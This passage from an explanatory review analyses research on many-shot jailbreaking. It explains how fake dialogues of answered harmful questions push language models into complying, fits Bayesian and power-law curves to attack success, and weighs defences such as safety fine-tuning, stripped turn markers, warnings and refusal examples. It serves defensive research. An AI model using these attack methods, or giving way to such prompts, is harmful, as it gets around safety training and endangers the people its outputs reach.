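| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | about 101 | 0.9% | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5 | about 202 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 51 | 48% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Making the harmful task 10,000 times less likely at the start only doubles the number of examples the attacker needs. A tester who stopped at 100 examples would call the second model safe, though it follows the same curve as the first and just needs more examples to reach the same point. If safety training only lowers the starting probability, a long enough prompt will always overcome it, and only the length of the context window protects the model. To remove the weakness, training would have to change what the model learns from the examples, by reducing K or ln(P⁺/P⁻) to zero.

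### Whether models really weigh evidence this way

The law assumes that language models behave at least approximately like Bayesian learners, and there is evidence against that. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner puts the chance of some outcome at 30%, its later predictions of that outcome, averaged over its own forecast of the next data, must still come to 30%. The models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should, so Falck and colleagues reject the Bayesian hypothesis. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, and other curves fit their data about as well. The law could still describe behaviour well even if it is wrong about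 the mechanism.

A rival account treats in-context learning as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) applies this account to many-shot attacks. Each harmful example, on this view, pushes the model's internal representations a little further towards compliance, much as training on it would. The paper proposes to counter the push with a single fixed safety example. If one safe example can offset many harmful ones, the simple Bayesian law is harder to defend, because the safe example would have to count as far stronger evidence than any of the harmful ones.

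There is also a version of the Bayesian law in which later examples count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, adopted it because earlier measurements had found that the effect of added examples follows a power law. Their log odds after N examples are

b + g × N^(1−d),

where b is the starting log odds, g is the strength of the evidence and d is a discount between 0 and 1. The tipping point is then (−b/g)^(1/(1−d)).

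This is more encouraging for defenders. If d is 0.5, doubling the size of b quadruples the tipping point, for example from 101 examples to 404, whereas Arora and colleagues' law would only double it to 202. Bigelow and colleagues tested their version on Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers to make the model adopt personas, such as a psychopathic one. The predicted tipping points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. They also shifted the tipping point without changing the examples. To do this, they added a persona's direction to the model's activations, which changes b in their equation. They left larger models to future work.

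### Where model size enters

None of these laws contains a term for the number of parameters, so size can matter only through the quantities fitted to each model. The same is true of theory about a different attack, in which the attacker submits many variations of one request until one works. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) predicts that all models follow a single family of curves once the number of attempts is rescaled by a value fitted to each model. The theory predicts the shape of the curve, but a given model's position on it has to be measured.

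In Arora and colleagues' law, a larger model that learns more efficiently from examples has a higher K, so it reaches its tipping point after fewer examples if nothing else changes, though something else probably does. If K doubles from 0.5 to 1 while better safety training lowers the starting probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the tipping point stays at 101 examples. Larger models are easier to attack with examples only if K × ln(P⁺/P⁻) grows by a larger proportion than ln(ρ⁻/ρ⁺).

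There is some evidence, at least in harmless tasks, that larger models let examples in the prompt override their prior expectations more readily. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples with reversed labels, so that positive statements counted as negative. Small models kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. Large models followed the examples, even though they may well have had stronger expectations to overcome. In terms of the Bayesian law, the weight of the evidence had grown faster than the strength of the prior. Instruction tuning, by contrast, strengthened the models' prior expectations more than it improved their ability to learn from examples.

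*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features of a task, while larger ones cover more features, so noise in the prompt distracts them more easily. This suggests that context influences larger models more, though the examples in a many-shot attack form a consistent pattern rather than noise. Arora and colleagues found another possible disadvantage of size in toy models, where fine-tuning shifted the prior more slowly in larger networks.

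Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct data in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They derive essentially the same law for models that process both images and text, and apply it to the Qwen3-VL family, among others. Their text attack generally succeeded less often on the larger Qwen3-VL models, both with and without harmful examples in the prompt. With no examples, it succeeded 37% of the time on the 2-billion-parameter model, 30% on the 4-billion one, and 21% on both the 8-billion and 30-billion ones. With 12 examples, the rates were 72%, 63%, 62% and 60%.

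The slopes are less reassuring. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful task, the 12 examples raised the log odds by 1.5 and 1.4 in the two smaller models and by about 1.8 in the two larger ones. The larger models seem to have learned somewhat more from each example, as we would expect from claim (b), but they started from lower odds. The gains also shrank as the prompt grew, which fits Bigelow and colleagues' version better than Arora and colleagues'. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the first four examples added 0.95 to the log odds and the last four added 0.44.

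If the average slopes continued in straight lines, the 30-billion-parameter model would become the easier of the two to attack after about 33 examples. By then the attack would succeed about 97% of the time on both models, so the crossover would hardly matter in practice. With a stronger starting prior, as in a model on which the attack almost never succeeds without examples, the lines could cross while both success rates were still low, and the difference in slope would then matter a great deal.

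## Experiments with many harmful examples on models of different sizes

The best-known evidence that larger models are easier to attack comes from experiments on many-shot jailbreaking that Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2024. They found that the attack becomes more effective along a simple curve as the number of examples grows, and that within one family of models it improved faster for larger models. But the result on size takes up only two short paragraphs and one graph, and later experiments on other models only partly support it.

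### How the attack works and how well it worked

The attacker writes an invented conversation in which a user asks harmful questions and an assistant answers all of them. The attacker then adds the question they want answered and sends the whole text to the model as a single prompt. Anil and colleagues generated hundreds of harmful answers for their experiments with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. The basic attack required access to a developer API, because chat services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

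The prompt contained only the examples and the final question, with no safety instruction, so any resistance came from the model's training. The experiments can therefore test claim (b), that vulnerability grows with size, but not claim (c), that dependence on instructions is the cause.

The experiments mainly targeted Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, and used three kinds of test. The first used malicious requests in four categories, and the second used yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy. The third used 568 harmless questions, and the attack counted as successful if the model answered with an insult. For the malicious requests, Claude 2.0 also classified the answers as harmful or not, and its labels matched human labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases.

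Anil and colleagues summarise the outcome by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for the malicious requests are more mixed:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
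| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Claude 2.0 still refused most violent requests after 205 examples, so "consistently" is too strong for that category. But the attack's success rate was still rising in every category at that point, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Other behaviours took far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. It gave the harmful answer to the personality questions almost every time after 128 examples.

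The experimenters also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the psychopathy questions. With enough examples, all of them gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time, so the weakness was not limited to Anthropic's models. The results provide little evidence about the effect of size, though, because the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters both gave that answer almost as often as possible.

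A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack worked on 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results for Claude 2.0, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, had worked on 2%. The team used GPT-4 to judge the answers, while HarmBench's creators used a judge of their own. This difference probably made the gap look smaller, because when the two judges disagreed on a large set of earlier answers, HarmBench's was about three times as likely as GPT-4 to be the one that labeled the answer harmful. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks raised its success rate to around 40%.

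### Whether the examples must match the request

An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge usually can't write examples that contain it, so it matters whether examples on one topic can get a model to answer harmful questions on another. Anil and colleagues tested this with final questions about deception. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from all three categories other than deception, it worked about as well as it did with examples of deception.

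For most categories, examples from other topics worked less well than matching ones, but they became more effective as their number grew. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could serve as a universal jailbreak, but they didn't build one, and their four categories are a narrow basis for the claim. The content of the examples also mattered, at least for Claude 2.0, because a narrow set failed where a varied one succeeded.

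### A curve that also fits harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-likelihood of particular harmful responses follows a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely the harmful response is at the start, the exponent α sets how fast added examples make it more likely, and K is the lower limit on the formula's value, however many examples are added. With a single example, the formula gives C + K.

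If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α × log n.

This is a straight line on a log-log graph, with intercept log C and slope −α. Going from 1 example to 10 therefore reduces the negative log-likelihood by the same factor as going from 10 to 100. With an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold increase in the number of examples divides it by about 3.2.

How these numbers relate to real behaviour depends on the test. The personality questions need only a "yes" or "no", so a negative log-likelihood of 0.1 means that the model gives the harmful answer about 90% of the time. The malicious requests call for long answers, and the measure covers every token of one scripted answer. It stayed in the hundreds even with 64 examples. A value of 400 would mean a probability of about 1 in 10^174 for that exact answer, yet with 64 examples Claude 2.0 gave harmful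 answers in other words to more than a third of the requests about deception.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They take this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, a developer may struggle to block the attack without also making the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

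A shared curve is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce similar curves. The Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues also fits such data about as well. The experimenters also looked for signs of learning inside the model. In ordinary conversations, they replaced the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of these words moved towards those of the proper labels. This shows that the model can work out the structure of a conversation from context, but not how it comes to give harmful answers.

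### Why a single attention head would produce a power law

To explain the curve, the original version of the paper analyses a toy model in which all information from the examples passes through one attention head. An attention head is a component that takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens and passes it on. The toy head gives every example the same weight, but it also gives some weight to a token that marks the start of the text. With n examples, the start token's share of the weight is

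c / (n + c),

where c is how strongly the head attends to the start token compared with one example. If c is 1, this share is 10% with 9 examples and 1% with 99.

If all the examples are identical, the head's output differs from its final value only because of the start token. That token's share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, which gives an exponent of 1.

Real examples share a message, such as "answer the harmful question", but each also has its own details. When the head averages n examples, the shared message remains and the details partly cancel. By the central limit theorem, the remaining details shrink in proportion to 1/√n. This is slower than 1/n, so they dominate and the exponent is 1/2.

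The rest of the toy model turns the head's output into an answer. When the output is close to its limit, a small change in it produces a proportionally small change in the probability of a harmful answer. The probability therefore approaches its own limit at the same rate, and so does the negative log-likelihood if the limiting probability is above zero.

In the later version of the paper, Anil and colleagues revised this argument and got an exponent of 1 for varied examples too. The details of the examples are as likely to raise the success rate as to lower it, so their direct effect cancels in an average over many random prompts. The remaining effect depends on the square of the leftover detail, and that square shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The revised argument is more relevant because the measured law also describes an average over many prompts.

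The experimenters left tests of this mechanism to future work, and it doesn't easily fit all of their data. On the malicious requests, the negative log-likelihood fell by less than half as the number of examples went from 1 to 64. It would have fallen to an eighth if the exponent were 1/2 and K were zero. A large K could explain the difference, but then no number of examples would make the scripted answers likely.

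The toy model also doesn't explain why larger models have larger exponents, even if it explains why the curve is a power law. A larger model might attend less to the start token, or extract the common message with less noise, but these differences would change C and leave the exponent the same for models of every size.

### The result on model size

Anil and colleagues attacked five models from the Claude 2.0 family, which they labelled tiny, small, medium, large and huge. All five had been trained partly with reinforcement learning. They fitted a separate power law to each model and found that larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. The larger models also had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the examples. Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models might be even more susceptible to the attack, and they expected this to continue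 unless researchers found a fix that did not harm the models' abilities.

A small difference in the exponent can matter a lot. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a target value T is

n = (C / T)^(1/α).

If a hypothetical small model has C = 10 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs 10² = 100 examples to reach a target of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. For a larger model with the same C and α = 0.7, the attacker needs 10^(1/0.7), or about 27 examples.

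The table adds a stricter target of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and two other ways a larger model might differ. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented model | C | α | Examples to reach 1 | Examples to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Larger model that learns faster | 10 | 0.7 | 27 | 720 |
| Larger model that starts closer to the harmful answer | 5.2 | 0.5 | 27 | 2,700 |
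| Larger model that learns faster and starts further away | 30 | 0.7 | 129 | 3,460 |

Two larger models each need 27 examples to reach the first target, but only one of them learns faster than the small model. At the stricter target, the faster learner needs about a quarter as many examples as the other. Counting examples at a single target therefore can't show whether a model learns faster or starts from a different point.

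The last row shows what might happen if the developer also gave the larger model more safety training. This model is harder to attack than the small one with fewer than 243 examples and easier with more.

### How much the size result can support

Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters the five models have, so other researchers cannot work out how much the exponent changes when a model doubles in size, or predict the exponent of a future model. They also cannot repeat the experiment, because the models, code and data are proprietary.

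The paper gives no error bars. Anil and colleagues explain that they were interested in trends across several datasets and considered precise numbers less valuable for that purpose. That is reasonable for the general claim that more examples help, since the effect is huge and appears in every test, but less so for comparing slopes between five models, where a reader needs to know whether neighbouring sizes differ by more than chance.

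The paper also has less data on model size than it appears to. It refers to an appendix for the size results on the insult test, but the appendix contains none. The only graph that compares the five Claude 2.0 models shows negative log-likelihoods between roughly 0.1 and 1, which are low enough to suggest short answers, probably those to the personality questions. If so, the published result measures how readily a model answers "yes" or "no" in character, and it may not apply to detailed instructions for causing harm.

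Differences in training could also have affected the comparison. Anil and colleagues say that all five models went through reinforcement learning, but not whether it was equally effective at every size. In their other experiments, safety training mainly changed the intercept (C) and left the exponent (the speed) alone, so uneven training would explain differences in C better than differences in speed.

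The original paper says that the attack "tends to be more effective on larger models", and Anthropic's summary for a general audience says this is "often" the case. Neither says the pattern holds for every task or model family.

### Whether larger models learn faster or start from a different point

An appendix to the paper complicates the claim that larger models learn faster. It contains a joint formula for the effects of model size and the number of examples, which the experimenters fitted to an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters:

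negative log-likelihood = C₁ × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α₁) + C₂ × (1 + N/N₀)^(−α₂).

Here n is the number of examples, N is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Unlike the simple power law, this formula stays finite when there are no examples, because 1 is added inside the brackets.

In this formula, the number of examples and the size of the model have separate effects. The exponent for examples, α₁, is the same for every size, and going from zero examples to 100 lowers the negative log-likelihood by the same amount in a small model and a large one. The larger model does better only because its second term is smaller, which lowers the whole curve. It therefore needs fewer examples to reach a given target, even though it learns no faster from them, and a small model might never reach that target.

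The joint formula fitted well on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that larger models have larger exponents on many tasks.

Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers fit the curves. Suppose two models both have C = 10 and an exponent of 0.5, but the large one has a floor of 0 and the small one a floor of 2. Between 1 example and 100, the large model's negative log-likelihood falls from 10 to 1, and the small model's falls from 12 to 3. A straight line through each pair of points on logarithmic scales gives apparent exponents of 0.5 and 0.3, so the large model seems to learn faster although the true exponents are equal. Anil and colleagues don't specify how they treated the floor when they compared the five sizes, so this could have contributed to their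 result.

However, the joint formula failed on the psychopathy questions, the only harmful behaviour for which the appendix reports a comparison. A formula with one exponent for all sizes should fail there if larger models learn harmful behaviour faster, but it could also have failed for another reason, such as differences in how each size had learned to answer these questions. The failure is therefore only weak support for the size result, though it does mean that the joint formula does not refute that result.

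Learning speed and starting point can change separately. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels for the user and the assistant in their insult test, the starting point (the intercept) shifted, but the learning speed (the slope) barely changed. Bigelow and colleagues, whose law also separates the two, reproduced the general pattern of many-shot learning in three models from different developers. But those models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so comparing them can't show which of the two changes with size.

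Some evidence from harmless tasks suggests that larger models gain more from many examples. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) compares models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters from two families. In both families, the larger model's score improved more between no examples and many. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, and the improvement can depend on a model's starting score as well as on how fast it learns.

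The Qwen3-VL models that Zhang, Mistry and colleagues attacked are a more useful case. As in the last row of the invented table, the larger models started with lower odds of giving a harmful answer, but the same examples raised those odds somewhat more.

### Later attacks with long prompts

In the 2024 experiments, adding more examples also made the prompt longer. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors. They tested models of several sizes from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled prompts of the same length with sets of 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples.

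The success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. When the prompt began with a malicious instruction, the success rate was high at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew longer, and rose again near the maximum length. A power law can't describe a curve that changes direction.

In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers led to more successful attacks than harmful ones at every prompt length, and meaningless filler text often worked at least as well. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage in varying the examples' topics. They suggest that the sources of the examples may explain the difference, since they used public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new examples.

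These results point to a different weakness, in which a long context makes refusal less reliable whatever the text contains. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) gives further evidence. Its attack, which surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless text, succeeded 54.5% of the time on a Mistral model, compared with 12.5% for many-shot jailbreaking. Across the four models tested, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded between 12.5% and 50% of the time.

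However, in-context learning explains two of the 2024 results that prompt length alone can't. Models insulted people who asked harmless questions, and examples about discrimination failed to elicit deception while varied examples succeeded.

The comparison is also limited because most prompts in the 2025 experiments contained a malicious instruction as well as examples. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though somewhat less with the longest prompts. Much of the study therefore measures the combined effect of two attacks, a malicious instruction and a long prompt.

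A test on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that training changes which kind of example a model is more vulnerable to. Before instruction tuning, the model was more vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. The instruction-tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. This may be partly because Meta included many-shot attacks in Llama 3.1's safety training.

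Kim and colleagues report that the larger Llama models were more vulnerable to meaningless filler. This matches the direction of the 2024 result but doesn't fit its explanation, because filler contains no harmful pattern to learn. The smallest Llama model also came from a different release than the others, so size was not the only difference. Kim and colleagues don't report a steady rise in vulnerability with size across both families. They measured success rates instead of likelihoods, so their results can't show whether the larger models had steeper learning curves.

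*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a more recent comparison, found instead that the larger of two gpt-oss models was more resistant. It tested attacks that prepare a model with a simulated conversation, along with several older attacks. Averaged over all of them, the success rate was 39.5% on gpt-oss-20b and 31.2% on gpt-oss-120b. Across model families, success rates did not follow size. Attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, more often than on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, and 62.5% of the time on Qwen3 8B. The study attributes the differences between families mainly to how developers trained the models.

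The averages include attacks that don't depend on in-context learning, which weakens them as evidence against the 2024 result. The two gpt-oss models are also much closer in parameters used per token than in total size. But the comparison still shows that a larger model from the same developer can be harder to attack overall.

The basic many-shot result has held up better than the result on size. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduces the power law on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples. One of its two authors, Nina Panickssery, also worked on the original paper, so the replication is not fully independent, but the model is openly available for anyone to test. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, published in May 2026, still treats the attack as a current problem for both downloadable and commercial models.

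None of these later studies fits the 2024 power law to several sizes of one model family. The best test would do this on an open family with known parameter counts and matched safety training, using enough examples to show where the curves cross. It would also need a control prompt of harmless text of the same length, to distinguish faster learning from the effect of length.

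## Experiments on how safety training and warnings change the many-example attack

Developers can defend a model against many-shot jailbreaking by training it further or by adding text to its prompts. In the power law that Anil and colleagues at Anthropic fitted in 2024, a defence can raise C (the starting point), which forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, or lower the exponent α (the learning speed). If α were zero, lengthening the prompt would not help the attacker.

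In most experiments, safety training has raised C and left α about the same, though one later experiment lowered α. A plain written warning cut the attack's success almost to zero, which counts somewhat against the idea that dependence on instructions makes models easy to attack.

### What a higher starting point is worth

If the curve's floor is zero, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α). The table shows this for invented models and a target negative log-likelihood of 1.

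| Invented model | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Slow learner after training that doubles C | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.7 | 27 |
| Fast learner after training that doubles C | 20 | 0.7 | 72 |
| Slow learner after training that halves α | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs against the slow learner, but multiplies it by only 2.7 against the fast one. If larger models do learn faster from harmful examples, the same rise in C protects them less. Halving the slow learner's exponent protects it as much as raising C tenfold.

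A higher C may still stop the attack in practice, because an attacker who needs 400 examples can't fit them in a context window with room for only 300. But attackers can combine many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak that lowers C, and halving C would bring the 400 examples back down to 100. Anil and colleagues therefore doubt that raising C alone is a lasting solution.

### Training that raised only the starting point

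Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during Anthropic's ordinary safety training. They used the insult test during both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the deception questions during reinforcement learning. Harmful answers became less likely at the start of the curve, but the exponent did not fall.

Most of the rise in C was probably real, though part of it could have been an artefact. Reinforcement learning can change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, which can make one scripted answer look less likely without making the model any safer. To check for this, the experimenters rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities in several ways. Even the most favourable rescaling moved the curve only slightly compared with the change during reinforcement learning.

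They then used supervised training against the attack itself. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, mixed harmful and harmless questions and answers in every combination, and always ended with a harmless answer. This training, which used up to about a billion tokens, made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples. But in tests with up to 30 examples, each added example still helped the attacker about as much as before the training.

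After enough training, adding more harmless examples to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave them without examples. But the model could still learn to give harmful answers from harmful examples in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning against the attack gave a similar result. The experimenters started with a version of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model, that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, and a preference model penalised harmful answers. C rose, while the exponent stayed about the same. Changing the share of attacks in the training prompts, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

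These results are strong evidence against doing more of the same training, but weaker evidence about very long prompts, because Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with no more than ten examples and extended a fitted line well beyond the lengths they tested. They leave open the possibility that a different kind of training could work. They also did not compare the effect of training across model sizes.

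### Whether larger models need more safety training

Arora and colleagues made that comparison with toy models. They generated artificial text from five random processes with different statistical patterns, and trained models of 8 million to 114 million parameters on equal amounts of all five. They used about the same amount of computation to train each model. The models with at least three layers (22 million parameters or more) could work out from examples in a prompt which process had produced them.

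The experimenters then fine-tuned each model on text from only one process, which stood for the behaviour a developer wants, while the other four stood for behaviour the developer wants to suppress. They put examples of the suppressed processes in the prompt to see how easily the models would return to them, and fitted their Bayesian law to the results.

A little fine-tuning barely changed the prior (the starting probability of each process). Past a certain amount of fine-tuning data, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more data to reach this point. But the models' knowledge of what each process produces changed after about the same amount of data at every model size.

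This suggests another way size could make models more vulnerable. If a developer gives every model the same amount of safety training, the larger ones may keep a higher prior for bad behaviour. It would then take fewer harmful examples to jailbreak them, even if they learned no faster from each one. This explanation doesn't involve dependence on instructions, so it would support claim (b), that vulnerability grows with size, but not claim (c), that dependence on instructions is the cause.

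The toy result may not carry over to real models, because the largest toy model had about a thousandth as many parameters as a large real one and learned from meaningless symbols. The kind of training also matters. Arora and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed more of the models' knowledge of the tasks, including the favoured one. It also made every curve they tried fit less well.

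They tested four kinds of curve on the toy models and on seven real models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave the real models reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench, with enough examples to fill each model's context window. The table gives each curve's typical error as a percentage of the average value it was meant to predict.

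| Curve | Toy models, fitted to all the data | Toy models, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Power law that stays finite with no examples | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic curve | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The curves fit the available data about equally well, and most of the differences on real models were not statistically significant. But the curves gave quite different predictions for longer prompts. The Bayesian law's predictions were the most accurate, though a version of it with more adjustable parameters did worst of all, with an error of 18.2%. The law's success therefore seems to depend on its simple formula as well as the theory behind it.

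A hypothetical case shows why this matters for safety testing. Suppose one power law has C = 10, an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, and another has C = 8, an exponent of 0.47 and a floor of 2. Between 1 and 30 examples, the two curves differ by less than half a unit, so a developer with noisy data from only short prompts might not be able to tell which one applies. At 10,000 examples, however, the first gives the harmful answer a probability of 53% and the second 12%.

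These comparisons concern how well the curves fit, so they don't establish whether the 405-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the harmful task became very high in both versions. This agrees with the result on Claude, even though Llama 3.1's safety training included many-shot attacks. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation on instruction tuning, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior.

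However, a lower prior for harmful behaviour can't fully explain this model's results. The tuned version generally learned better from examples than the base version, except on harmful requests, so training may also have affected how it responded to harmful examples. Kim and colleagues found that the same tuning left the model more vulnerable after long runs of harmless examples, which a lower prior doesn't explain.

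### An experiment that changed the exponent

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that fine-tuning can lower the exponent after all. Its experiments trained the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning, and many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer.

The experimenters also tested a defence that needs no training. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a company that runs a model can strip these markers from users' input. The attacker then has to invent labels for the fake conversation. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented labels.

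The experiments tested each defence on four sets of attacks, with 28 examples in the second new set of harmful requests and 48 in the others. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's answer inappropriate.

| Test | No added defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests like those in training | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| First new set of harmful requests | 29% | 0% | 1% |
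| Second new set of harmful requests | 21% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% |

A high enough C could also have kept the attack from working with 48 examples, so the slopes are better evidence than these rates that the exponent changed. On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's curve was flat or sloped slightly the other way, so added examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth set, harmful requests like those in training, the curve became flatter, but added examples still made the harmful answer more likely.

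The study estimates that an attack of this last kind would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. It describes this as four times the model's context window, which it gives as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit. On this set, fine-tuning seems to have slowed the attack without removing the danger.

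The study attributes its disagreement with Anil and colleagues to its use of invented labels in training, but the length of its training attacks is another plausible reason. Those attacks had up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults, and its tests used no more than that. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. A model may learn to resist attacks of familiar lengths and still fail against longer ones. To settle this, researchers would need to test the fine-tuned model on prompts several times longer than any in its training.

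Fine-tuning did little damage to useful in-context learning, which Anil and colleagues had feared it would harm. The model did as well as before at labeling digits as odd or even, a task it could learn only from examples. It refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on a conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. The main loss was in style. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' answers in ordinary conversations, it preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%.

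All of these results come from a single small model, with 8 billion parameters, and size could matter for the other defence. The experimenters suspect that stripping the markers worked partly because the model had trouble understanding the invented labels. If so, the model was harmless partly because it was less capable, and a larger model, which would probably understand the labels better, would lose some of this protection.

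### Warnings and examples of refusal

Anthropic had already added mitigations to its own systems when it announced the attack. The paper describes tests of two defences that add text to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

One defence put 20 harmful questions before the attacker's prompt, each answered with a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written. The other put a warning before the prompt and a shorter reminder after it. The warning said that the question might be an attempt to trick the model into acting against its values, and that the model could refuse. It also said that the question might be harmless, so the model should judge the intent.

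With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warning. The warning also kept the rate low against shorter attacks. The main text gives these figures for questions about deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since the undefended rate of 61% is closer to the average in the earlier experiments (about 59%) than to their rate for deception (73%).

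This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of claim (c). When trained refusal was the model's only protection, it failed most of the time, and adding an instruction to the prompt made the model far more robust. Defenders can evidently use the same readiness to act on text in the prompt that attackers exploit.

But the warning still depended on training. It did not list forbidden topics or order the model to refuse, so it could only work if Claude 2.0 already had some idea of what its values ruled out. The experiment therefore compares trained refusal with and without an added instruction, and does not fully test claim (c).

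The contrast between 2% and 54% also doesn't prove that instructions work better than examples. The warning came both before and after the attack, while the refusals came only before it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* shows how much this can matter. Its single safety example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, changed the success rate of a 32-example attack on Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

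| Position of the refusal example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the attacker's final question | 4.2% |

So an example of refusal can work about as well as a warning if it comes last. The study is inconsistent about whether the undefended rate of 63.5% is for attacks with 32 examples or 64, but the effect of position is too large for this to matter much. That effect also counts against the simple Bayesian law, in which the order of the examples makes no difference.

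The safety prompt's position may also explain why it had so little effect in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. It came at the start of the conversation, whereas Anthropic's reminder came after everything the attacker had written, so no later text could outweigh the reminder.

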